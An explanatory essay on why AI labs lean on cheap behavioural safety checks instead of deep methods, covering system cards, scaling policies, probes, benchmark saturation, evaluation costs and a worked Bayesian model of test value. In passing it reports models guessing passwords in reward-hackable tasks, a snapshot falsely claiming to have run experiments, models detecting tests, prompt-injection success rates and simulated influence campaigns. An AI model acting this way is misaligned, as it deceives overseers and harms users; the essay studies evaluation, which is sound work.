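# Why Cheap Safety Checks Crowd Out Expensive Deep Methods in AI Labs

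## The checks labs run and the claim about cost

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Before releasing a new model, a lab tests whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it lies, cheats or works around its instructions. Labs mostly do this by setting the model tasks and watching what it does. They can't get the answers by reading code, because a model's behaviour develops during training, which Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* as "sort of growing it", and no programmer writes it line by line.

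Tests of this kind are quick and nearly always return a score. Researchers can also use slower methods, such as studying a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does, or trying to prove mathematically that it will never do a particular thing. Labs rely on these much less. One explanation is cost, since slow methods often use up their budget without giving an answer, and a lab with a launch date prefers a method that is sure to return something. A simpler, competing explanation is that labs may not yet have learned much from the slow methods.

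### One model from training to launch

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names: Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how it tested the model. A system card is a lab's report of the tests it ran on a model it is releasing.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. In post-training, the lab shapes the model into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. Anthropic saved copies of the model, called snapshots, and tested them throughout post-training. Fairly early on, staff noticed that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, then rewarded it for guessing one. An audit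 found that about half of the computer-use tasks encouraged cheating or left room for it, and Anthropic removed those from future training runs. That was too late for this model, which still tried to guess credentials every time in a test designed to check for this behavior, as did every other Claude model in the comparison.

Anthropic also tested weapons-related abilities on a "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the usual safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability. Outside evaluators tested various versions, and Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model. The large automated test of the model's conduct ran on the final snapshot, but most of the slower work used earlier ones. Experts probing for weapons help generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and the readings of the model's internal activity all came from an early snapshot. Anthropic had little time to do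 this work on the final snapshot, since the model's knowledge runs to June 2026, at most about three months before the launch.

The company itself decides whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in-house experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what deployment to allow. They afterwards inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

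Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework like this, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra, launched two days after Anthropic's release, was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI still launched the model, but the rating changed the terms. OpenAI strengthened its protections and had announced beforehand that only a group of testers would initially get the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

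### The families of method

A behavioural evaluation measures only what a model outputs or does. A static evaluation is a fixed list of questions with a fixed scoring method. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test uses multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, while human experts average 0.221. Once someone has written a test like this, a lab can run it on every later model for little more than the cost of computing.

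In red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A red-teaming sprint limits the search to hours or days. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In a related exercise, five biologists with PhDs, paired with language-model experts, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease.

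In an automated behavioural audit, models both run the tests and score the results. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions on each model, using about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. In each session, an investigator model sets up a simulated situation and plays the user. It gives the model under test real tools on an isolated computer if needed, and can rewind to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and flattery. Anthropic cautions that the scores are often hard to interpret as absolute values and are useful mainly for comparing models.

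White-box analysis covers any method that reads or changes a model's internals, which are its weights (the numbers that training fixes) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text). The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise one thing, such as a request for help with hacking, from the activations alone. A more ambitious tool in Anthropic's assessment turns an activation into an English description. In one session, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 wrote that a new game strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although the model had no means of running anything. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations at that point included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

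Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of white-box research that tries to explain how a model computes its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering, one of the field's two main approaches, into three steps: taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. The other approach, which includes probes, starts from a concept and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. One of the paper's examples of reverse engineering is a small model that had learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Researchers found that it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. If researchers could explain a large model's honesty that well, they could hope to predict what it would do on inputs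 nobody had tried.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification. For an image classifier f and a photograph x that it labels correctly, a typical specification is that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by no more than some small amount ε. A proof covers every such image, which sampling cannot do. But a proof requires a mathematical specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "never deceives the user". Anthropic does not list formal proof among the methods for its alignment assessment, which tests whether the model pursues the goals it was given.

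The remaining family is trials with human subjects. An uplift trial measures what a model adds by comparing people who have its help with people who do not. Such a trial can be run without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited two groups of biology novices to work at computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical training and some knowledge of Python did the longer coding tasks.

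### Cheap versus expensive, shallow versus deep

Cheapness and depth are separate properties, and neither follows from whether a method is behavioural or white-box. A cheap check is a safety test that takes hours or days, that a lab can repeat on each new model, and that nearly always returns a score. A deep method seeks the cause of a model's behaviour or a guarantee about it, which takes weeks to years of work with an uncertain outcome.

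Probes show how far the two can come apart. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the ones Google DeepMind developed to catch users asking its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. As the model reads a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it produces a list of activations x₁, …, xₙ at some middle layer. The simplest probe multiplies each of these by a learned list of weights w and averages the results:

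score = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

where b is a learned constant. If the score, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, passes a threshold, the system can step in. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra expense is this bit of arithmetic. The best probes (somewhat more elaborate than the formula) did about as well as a full language model reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google uses them to watch users rather than to vet a model before launch, but the technique is the same in both settings, and Anthropic lists probing among its own pre-release methods.

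Developing the probes took research. Those trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and training on long prompts increased the training cost more than tenfold. Running the probes, however, costs almost nothing. They are shallow in the sense used here because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe picks up a correlation between activations and a label, which may not be what causes the behaviour.

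The opposite case is a trial that takes a great deal of time but doesn't examine the model's internals. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped lab. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, almost 24,000 participant-hours at full attendance. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models. The researchers asked both groups to carry out the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without (5.2% and 6.6%). Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate ran from roughly a quarter of the internet-only group's rate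 to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks suggested a modest benefit from AI, about 1.4-fold, but its interval still included no benefit.

By these definitions, the probe is a cheap check even though it reads activations, and the laboratory trial is neither a cheap check nor a deep method. How labs treat the trial can therefore help show whether they avoid work simply because it is expensive. Anthropic says that for models that do not push the frontier, it may leave out high-effort work such as uplift trials because the results would probably not change its risk assessment. That low chance is a reason to skip the work because the work takes so much effort.

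### The claim in five premises

The argument that cost drives labs towards cheap checks needs all of the following:

1. Attempts at deep methods cost more than cheap checks and more often end without an answer.
2. Labs choose their methods under deadlines.
3. Because of those costs and deadlines, labs adopt cheap checks.
4. Adopting cheap checks reduces the amount of deep work that gets done.
5. The deep work that labs give up would have produced safety information that matters.

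Anthropic (2026) gives the most direct testimony on premise 1. Announcing version 3.0 of its scaling policy, the company wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It therefore cannot argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long wet-lab trial to learn more, and the result was still ambiguous, in part because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The trial was inconclusive in the claim's sense, meaning that it ended without evidence either way on its question. But a wet-lab trial is not a deep method, so this episode is better evidence about slow work in general than about interpretability or proof.

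Labs face real deadlines, but they partly set their own. Anthropic (2026) reports in its running history of the policy that in 2024 it overran a three-month testing interval by three days to improve the quality of its evaluations, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This weakens Premise 2 but doesn't refute it, since a lab can sometimes move a deadline it finds harmful. Labs have less control over competitive pressure. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

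Premise 3 is a causal claim, and the fact that labs run many cheap checks does not establish it. A lab that ships several models a year has another good reason to like such checks, because it wants the same measurement on each model so it can compare them.

Crowding out, the subject of premise 4, means that cheap checks reduce the amount of deep work, not just that they outnumber it. The gap between four thousand audit sessions and a handful of white-box findings might reflect only the difference in their cost. Cheap checks can even support the slower work, as when Anthropic applied its activation-reading tool to transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Showing displacement would require evidence that cheap checks took people, computing or management attention that would otherwise have gone to deep methods.

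Premise 5 matters most for safety, and some people inside the labs expect it to become more pressing. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in early September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. This is a forecast of what such techniques could add. On Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's white-box work found problems much like those in earlier models, and the company took none of them as a sign of significant misalignment.

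### The rival explanation

Perhaps labs use deep methods less because those methods have worked less well. In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote that mechanistic interpretability still had "considerable distance to cover" before satisfactory progress on most of its goals. The review is nearly two years old, and labs have since put white-box tools to practical use, but the researchers had reason to want their field to look good, which makes their admission more credible. If so, a lab that spends its testing budget on behavioural audits is choosing the more effective method, and the cost of failure isn't needed to explain that choice.

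The two accounts overlap, because "more often ends without an answer" is part of premise 1 and also one way of working less well. They differ on what would happen if failure cost little. If cost is the obstacle, a lab that could try a deep method at little expense, or with someone else bearing the loss, would try it much more often, even if the method worked no better than before. Lowering the cost would change little if performance is the obstacle, because even successful attempts give the lab little it can act on. The lab would change its mind if a deep method found something important, whatever the cost.

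Making attempts cheaper or insuring them helps with the first problem, while the second needs better methods. Google's probes cost almost nothing to run and work about as well as the alternative, so they fit both accounts and offer no quick way to choose between them.

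## What makes an attempt inconclusive and what it costs

People run safety tests to update their beliefs about a model. How much a result should change those beliefs depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model deceives users, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then passes a test that deceptive models pass only a tenth as often as honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/10, so the odds fall to 1 to 40 and the chance to about 2.4%. If deceptive models passed just as often as honest ones, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would still be 20%.

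An attempt is inconclusive if it ends with a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the question that prompted it. This includes a project that stops without a result, as long as researchers were about as likely to get stuck on a safe model as on an unsafe one. There is no exact cutoff for "close to 1". A ratio of 2 would raise the 20% to 33%, which a lab might act on if the question concerned bioweapons and ignore if it concerned flattery.

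### Negative, null, saturated and falsely reassuring results

When a test that would probably find a dangerous ability doesn't find it, that negative result is an answer. In July 2026, for instance, Claude Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26 out of 32 on two simulated influence campaigns, and Anthropic concluded that the model would need substantial human direction to run a real one.

A null result means that a comparison found no difference larger than chance would explain. Its value depends on how large a difference the study could have missed, and the laboratory trial with novices could have missed a large one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, produced a more useful null result. The study gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of changing people's minds and, in one condition, told it to use manipulative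 tactics such as appeals to fear. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies used such tactics with that instruction and 8.8% without it. Yet the study found no significant difference between the two conditions in how often people shifted their beliefs or acted on them. With roughly 1,100 people per condition in an average domain, this is decent evidence that the extra manipulation did not have a large effect beyond that of the other condition.

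Saturation concerns the test's range. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. They compare the best score s₁ with the fifth-best s₅ on a test of n questions:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

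SE estimates the noise in the gap between the two scores. The formula divides by √n rather than n so that a few very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated just because of their size. On a 400-question test with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 91%, the index is 0.78, which counts as high. If the fifth model scored 75%, the index would drop to 0.03. Five models that all scored around 30% would also get a high index, but Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, since better models could still get clearly different scores. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated.

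A saturated test can still settle a question. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in a set of hacking tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This shows that the models can do tasks of that length, but not how much harder a task they could manage, which is often what a lab needs to know to judge the danger.

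False reassurance happens when people take a clean result as evidence of safety but the model has the problem anyway. This can happen in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Anthropic reports tests in which an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning off, 0.15% of the tries succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker on the same scenarios, and the rate rose to 40.3%, with at least one success in every scenario. Anthropic considers that practice a greater advantage than an attacker would have in real conditions. The first figure was accurate for the weak attacker, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of the model's general resistance.

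### Declared and hidden inconclusiveness

Sometimes the people who did the work declare it inconclusive. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, quotes Apollo's judgment that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Interpretability projects also tend to fail visibly. When Google DeepMind spent months on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's activations into readable parts, the researchers could see whether they had got what they wanted.

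A behavioural evaluation returns a number even when it hasn't answered the question, so an inconclusive result can go unnoticed. Token limits can cause this. AISI's hacking exercise "The Last Ones" takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. An evaluator who allowed 2.5 million, the limit in the hacking tests mentioned earlier, would have recorded a failure for every model, skilled or not. That failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1, but in a results table it looks the same as a real inability.

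A low pass mark can hide the same problem. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) recounts that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time on the original airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Someone who saw only that score could not have known that an agent could get it by doing nothing.

Hidden cases can also come to light slowly. In 2026 Anthropic retired a prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores barely distinguished them. Some reports fall between the two kinds. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, and called this its most encouraging finding. It also warned that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. A reader who remembers only the headline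 will count that as a clean pass. That is a real risk, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier scored a misleading zero for bad behaviour.

Failures of deep methods can also go unnoticed, since a neat account of a model's internals may be wrong. But anyone counting failures will find most of the stalled interpretability projects and miss many of the behavioural tests that produced a score but no answer. People inside a lab therefore probably overestimate how much more often deep work ends without an answer, though nobody has measured the true difference.

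### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

The test that gave a negative result for Opus 5 in July gave no result for Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic uses it to place models on a two-tier scale of harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships with people, exploit their trust, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

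In the test, the model gets a simulated set of social media platforms and tools for obtaining accounts, posting, and tracking the response. It must run a campaign over several simulated weeks while the platforms ban accounts and limit how fast it can post. In one scenario, it must depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and in the other, inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, for 48 runs in all. At higher levels, the model must manage more fake personas and platforms for longer. The published figure is the median of the eight hardest runs, scored against a 32-point rubric. Anthropic uses the helpful-only version of each model because the finished models refuse the task.

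| Model (helpful-only) | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Polarisation, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored at or near the maximum the simulation could measure, and the campaign's targets were users simulated by Claude. Tier 2 depends partly on effects on real people, such as whether someone comes to trust the model and whether a changed belief lasts.

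By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the test isn't saturated, because only one of the five models is near the top and the others trail it by a clear margin. Anthropic means, more narrowly, that the test has no room left above the scores where the threshold lies. Anthropic had only recently rebuilt the test for Opus 5, making the models find phone numbers and email addresses for their accounts, adding orders that changed a campaign's goal halfway through, and tightening the scoring. It reported the ceiling in the next model card to use the rebuilt test, dated 1 September.

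It is fair to call the result inconclusive for Tier 2 as a whole, but it did contain information. Tier 2 requires both operational skill and influence over real people, and only the skill was tested. A low score is enough to rule a model out, which is how Anthropic could clear Opus 5, but a high score can't show that a model has reached Tier 2. Mythos 5.1 scored too high to be ruled out, so Tier 2 should seem more likely than it did in July, though the score doesn't establish it.

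The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6*, about an earlier model, that if a model aces every test for a property, the lab should either presume the model has it or accept that it needed better tests. Anthropic took the second course with Mythos 5.1 and said it was developing a more realistic evaluation, but it released the model without waiting for one. The objection about simulated users still has force, though. When the Google DeepMind researchers generated artificial conversations to enlarge their data, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real people, which they attributed to differences in how real and synthetic participants behave.

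A conclusive version would need harder campaigns, so that models just short of the threshold and models past it get different scores. It would also have to record how often a human stepped in and test the models on real people. Involving them takes a lot of work. For example, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies across three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries, under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, talked with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of information cards, and rated the belief again. They then chose whether to sign a petition, seek advice or give up part of a bonus. Finally, the researchers debriefed them and revealed that the charities, investment funds and food supplements were invented.

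Even this would not settle Tier 2. The researchers measured beliefs after one conversation, not weeks later. Success in one subject did not predict success in another, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed a significant difference, so one study in one place would not be enough. Ethics rules also forbid experimenters to cause real harm, and no committee might approve a test in which a model secretly works on people's political beliefs for weeks. If so, Anthropic can hope to improve its answer but not to complete it.

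### What an attempt costs

Computing is the easiest cost to price. The figures from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, date from April 2026 and include some of its own estimates. AISI has published the cost of its hacking tests, and *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) takes another figure from an AISI paper. Axios reported the most expensive single item in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026).

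| What the money buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a hacking task, up to 50 million tokens | about $10 on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
| One 10-hour attack by Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated network, 100 million tokens | about $80 | Bowley |
| RE-Bench: one pass through seven AI research tasks, processor time only | $140–$840 | Hugging Face |
| GAIA: one agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 | Hugging Face |
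| MLE-Bench: one attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench: one agent trying to replicate 20 research papers, with grading | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard: nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | about $40,000 | Hugging Face |
| One unpublished software flaw | $50,000–$100,000 | Axios |

Most of these tests measure general ability rather than safety, but labs test for dangerous abilities in much the same way, by giving an agent tools and a long task. A single run is cheap but proves little, so the test has to be repeated, which raises the cost. On τ-bench, agents that succeeded 60% of the time on a single run could fall to 25% when they had to succeed on all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

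Larger token budgets add to the cost. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling added five percentage points, going from 40% to 60% would take four doublings, or 16 times the money. Researchers can shrink a fixed list of questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but Hugging Face puts the best reduction for agent tests at a factor of 2 to 3.5.

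These sums are small for a large lab. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even the $320,000 version would add less than 1%. If cost drives the labs' choice of methods, it is unlikely to be the cost of computing for behavioural tests. Academic groups, government institutes and journalists run out of money much sooner.

Some test materials are expensive to buy. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At the prices in the table, ten flaws would cost between $500,000 and $1 million before anyone ran a model. One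 AI company dismissed the worry and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the money, but it would make other people's systems part of the test.

Labs rarely publish the cost of staff time. Anthropic says its alignment assessment of Opus 5 took "many person-days of expert time", with specialists reading hundreds of transcripts by hand while software produced tens of thousands and screened 15% of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. Automated checks also need human work. The Google DeepMind team collected 5,401 human judgements on 499 replies to check the model that scored manipulative tactics, and those covered only one of the study's three subjects. Public prices for interpretability projects and formal proofs are hard to find, so nobody outside the labs can say how many dollars these deep methods cost. Salaries probably make up a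 much larger share of that cost than they do for a benchmark run.

Testers can run out of time before they run out of money. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and hit its usage limit before they can finish a large evaluation. A slow method may then give an inconclusive result even if it would have worked with another month.

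Every attempt also takes time that people could have spent on other work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard stopped evaluating new models to work on making its scores more reliable. The models it didn't test as a result are a loss that doesn't appear in any budget. An inconclusive attempt involves the same kind of loss but produces less.

Finally, it is awkward to admit that a test gave no answer. When Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had outgrown its tests, thezvi accused it of proceeding "on the basis of vibes". Anthropic might have avoided that charge by printing the scores without comment. The penalty seems to have been mild, since the company used the word "inconclusive" in the executive summary for Mythos 5.1 and launched the model that day. Outside testers may have more to lose. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that they depend on companies' voluntary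 access and so "have to stay on their good side". A tester who has used up a scarce slot and has nothing to report may worry about not being invited back.

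## Choosing between a cheap check and a deep one: a worked model

Imagine a lab with a 30-day release window, the time between a testable version of its model and the launch. It can fill the window with cheap checks that take 2 days each and give an answer 90% of the time, or with one deep study that takes all 30 days and gives an answer 20% of the time. All the numbers about this lab are invented, because labs do not publish such figures for their own methods. The example can show how the choice works, but not how large the real quantities are.

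### Cost per answer

Suppose the lab repeats a method until it gets an answer, and each attempt succeeds with probability p whatever happened before. It needs 1/p attempts on average, so if one attempt takes c days, an answer takes c/p days:

cheap check: 2 / 0.9 ≈ 2.2 days per answer

deep study: 30 / 0.2 = 150 days per answer

On average, an answer from the deep study takes 67.5 times as long as one from the cheap check. The study's length accounts for a factor of 15, and its lower chance of producing an answer accounts for only a factor of 4.5. If the lab could make the deep study as reliable as the cheap check, an answer would still take 33 days. This counts against the claim that unanswered attempts drive the choice, because a lab that cared only about the time per answer would avoid the deep study even if it rarely failed.

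The deadline makes failure more important than the averages suggest. The 150-day average for the deep study spans five windows, but the lab has only one, so it gets a single try and ends with nothing four times out of five. With fifteen cheap checks, it can expect 13 or 14 answers and is practically certain of at least one. A manager who has to bring some result to the launch meeting has an obvious reason to choose the cheap checks.

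### Strength of evidence

Cost per answer treats all answers as equally informative. Suppose instead that a bad result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 from a cheap check and 20 from the deep study.

Likelihood ratios multiply when the results are independent, so fifteen bad results from cheap checks give 1.5¹⁵, or about 438. That is far stronger evidence than the deep study's 20, which eight bad results would be enough to exceed. Independent here means that if we already know whether a model is safe, the result of one check doesn't help us predict the result of another.

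Now suppose the fifteen checks share one flaw. For example, they might all use the same judge model, which mistakes role-play for deceit. Once the first check comes back bad, the other fourteen will too, whether or not the model being tested is safe, so each of those fourteen has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the combined ratio is still 1.5.

A blind spot can also make clean results unreliable, for example if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well throughout. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if all the results come from a single policy that the model adopts under test, no combination of tests can reveal more than that policy does.

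Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so we can compare the two options by their averages, including failed attempts. The deep study has a one-in-five chance of adding ln 20, so its bad result adds 0.2 × ln 20 ≈ 0.60 on average. One bad answer from a cheap check adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The deep study therefore provides more evidence on average when the fifteen cheap checks are equivalent to fewer than about 1.5 independent ones, or 1.6 after allowing for the tenth of cheap checks that return nothing.

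### How much real tests overlap

Statisticians have a standard formula for what n overlapping measurements are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0 the answer is n, and if ρ is 1 the answer is 1.

Recent measurements of ρ come from judge models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel of ten judges, which used five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each much more accurate, at 91–93% on the main dataset, but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

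In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel got 72.0% right, compared with 71.8% for its best member and roughly 94% for a simulated panel of equally accurate independent judges.

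Applied to the imaginary lab's fifteen checks, the measured correlations give these values:

| Average error correlation | Source of the correlation | Worth of 15 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | full independence | 15 |
| 0.21 | ten open-weight judges, Hossain and colleagues | 3.8 |
| 0.39 | nine judges, Kohli | 2.3 |
| 0.56 | three frontier judges, Hossain and colleagues | 1.7 |
| 0.60 | the same three on a second dataset, Hossain and colleagues | 1.6 |
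| 1 | one blind spot common to all | 1 |

Even at the highest measured correlation, the fifteen checks are roughly at the break-even point of 1.5 to 1.6. But the correlations were measured between judges answering the same question. A lab's checks cover different questions, which should reduce their overlap, though using one judge for all of them tends to increase it.

Safety benchmarks overlap a good deal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight of them, using responses from up to 192 models. Three underlying traits accounted for 77% of the variation between models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found the same pattern in general ability tests, where the six scores on a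 popular leaderboard behaved like about 1.7 separate measurements. These are correlations between the tests' scores, not between their errors. Two good tests of the same trait should agree, but a lab that runs both still learns little from the second.

However many checks of the same kind are added, the effective number of checks can never exceed 1/ρ. For Kohli's judges, that limit is about 2.6. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

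Adding different kinds of judges helps more than just adding more judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.88 to 3.83, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the three frontier judges from different companies had the most accurate majority vote on that dataset, 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel, so the accuracy of individual judges can matter more than their independence.

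### Evidence that can change the decision

Even strong evidence is useless to a lab if it wouldn't change what the lab does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal, used optimally, would reduce expected loss. Doctors apply the same idea when they order tests. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient.

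Suppose the lab thinks there is a 2% chance that its model is unsafe, and it will hold the release if that chance reaches 10%. In odds, these are 1 to 49 and 1 to 9, so evidence can change the decision only if its likelihood ratio is at least 49/9, or about 5.4. One bad result from the cheap check raises the chance to 3.0%, so the lab still releases the model. Four independent bad results from cheap checks raise it to 9.4%, just below the threshold, and five raise it to 13.4%. A single bad result from the deep study raises it from 2% to 29%.

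The 10% rule depends on what the lab stands to lose. Kaur shows that a lab should release a model when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L, where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay. Holding at 10% corresponds to L = 9, which is lenient if the danger is a catastrophe. With L = 100, the lab would hold at about 1%, so it would hold a model with a 2% risk until clean results had roughly halved the odds.

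To value each option, the lab also needs to know how often safe models get bad results. Suppose that when the cheap check gives an answer, the result is bad for 60% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones, and that when the deep study does, the result is bad for 80% and 4%. These rates give the same ratios as before, 1.5 and 20. Suppose also that the lab loses 100 points for a needless delay and 900 for an unsafe release. If it releases without testing, it loses an average of 2% of 900, or 18 points, all of which a perfect test would save.

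| How the lab uses the window | Average saving, in points |
|---|---|
| One cheap check | 0 |
| Five independent cheap checks | 0.2 |
| Fifteen independent cheap checks | 3.3 |
| Fifteen cheap checks with one blind spot | 0 |
| One deep study | 2.1 |

If the deep study gives an answer, it catches 80% of the unsafe models, or 1.6% of all cases, which saves 14.4 points. It also raises false alarms in 3.9% of cases, which subtracts 3.9 points and leaves a net saving of 10.5. The study has a 20% chance of giving an answer, so its expected saving is 2.1 points.

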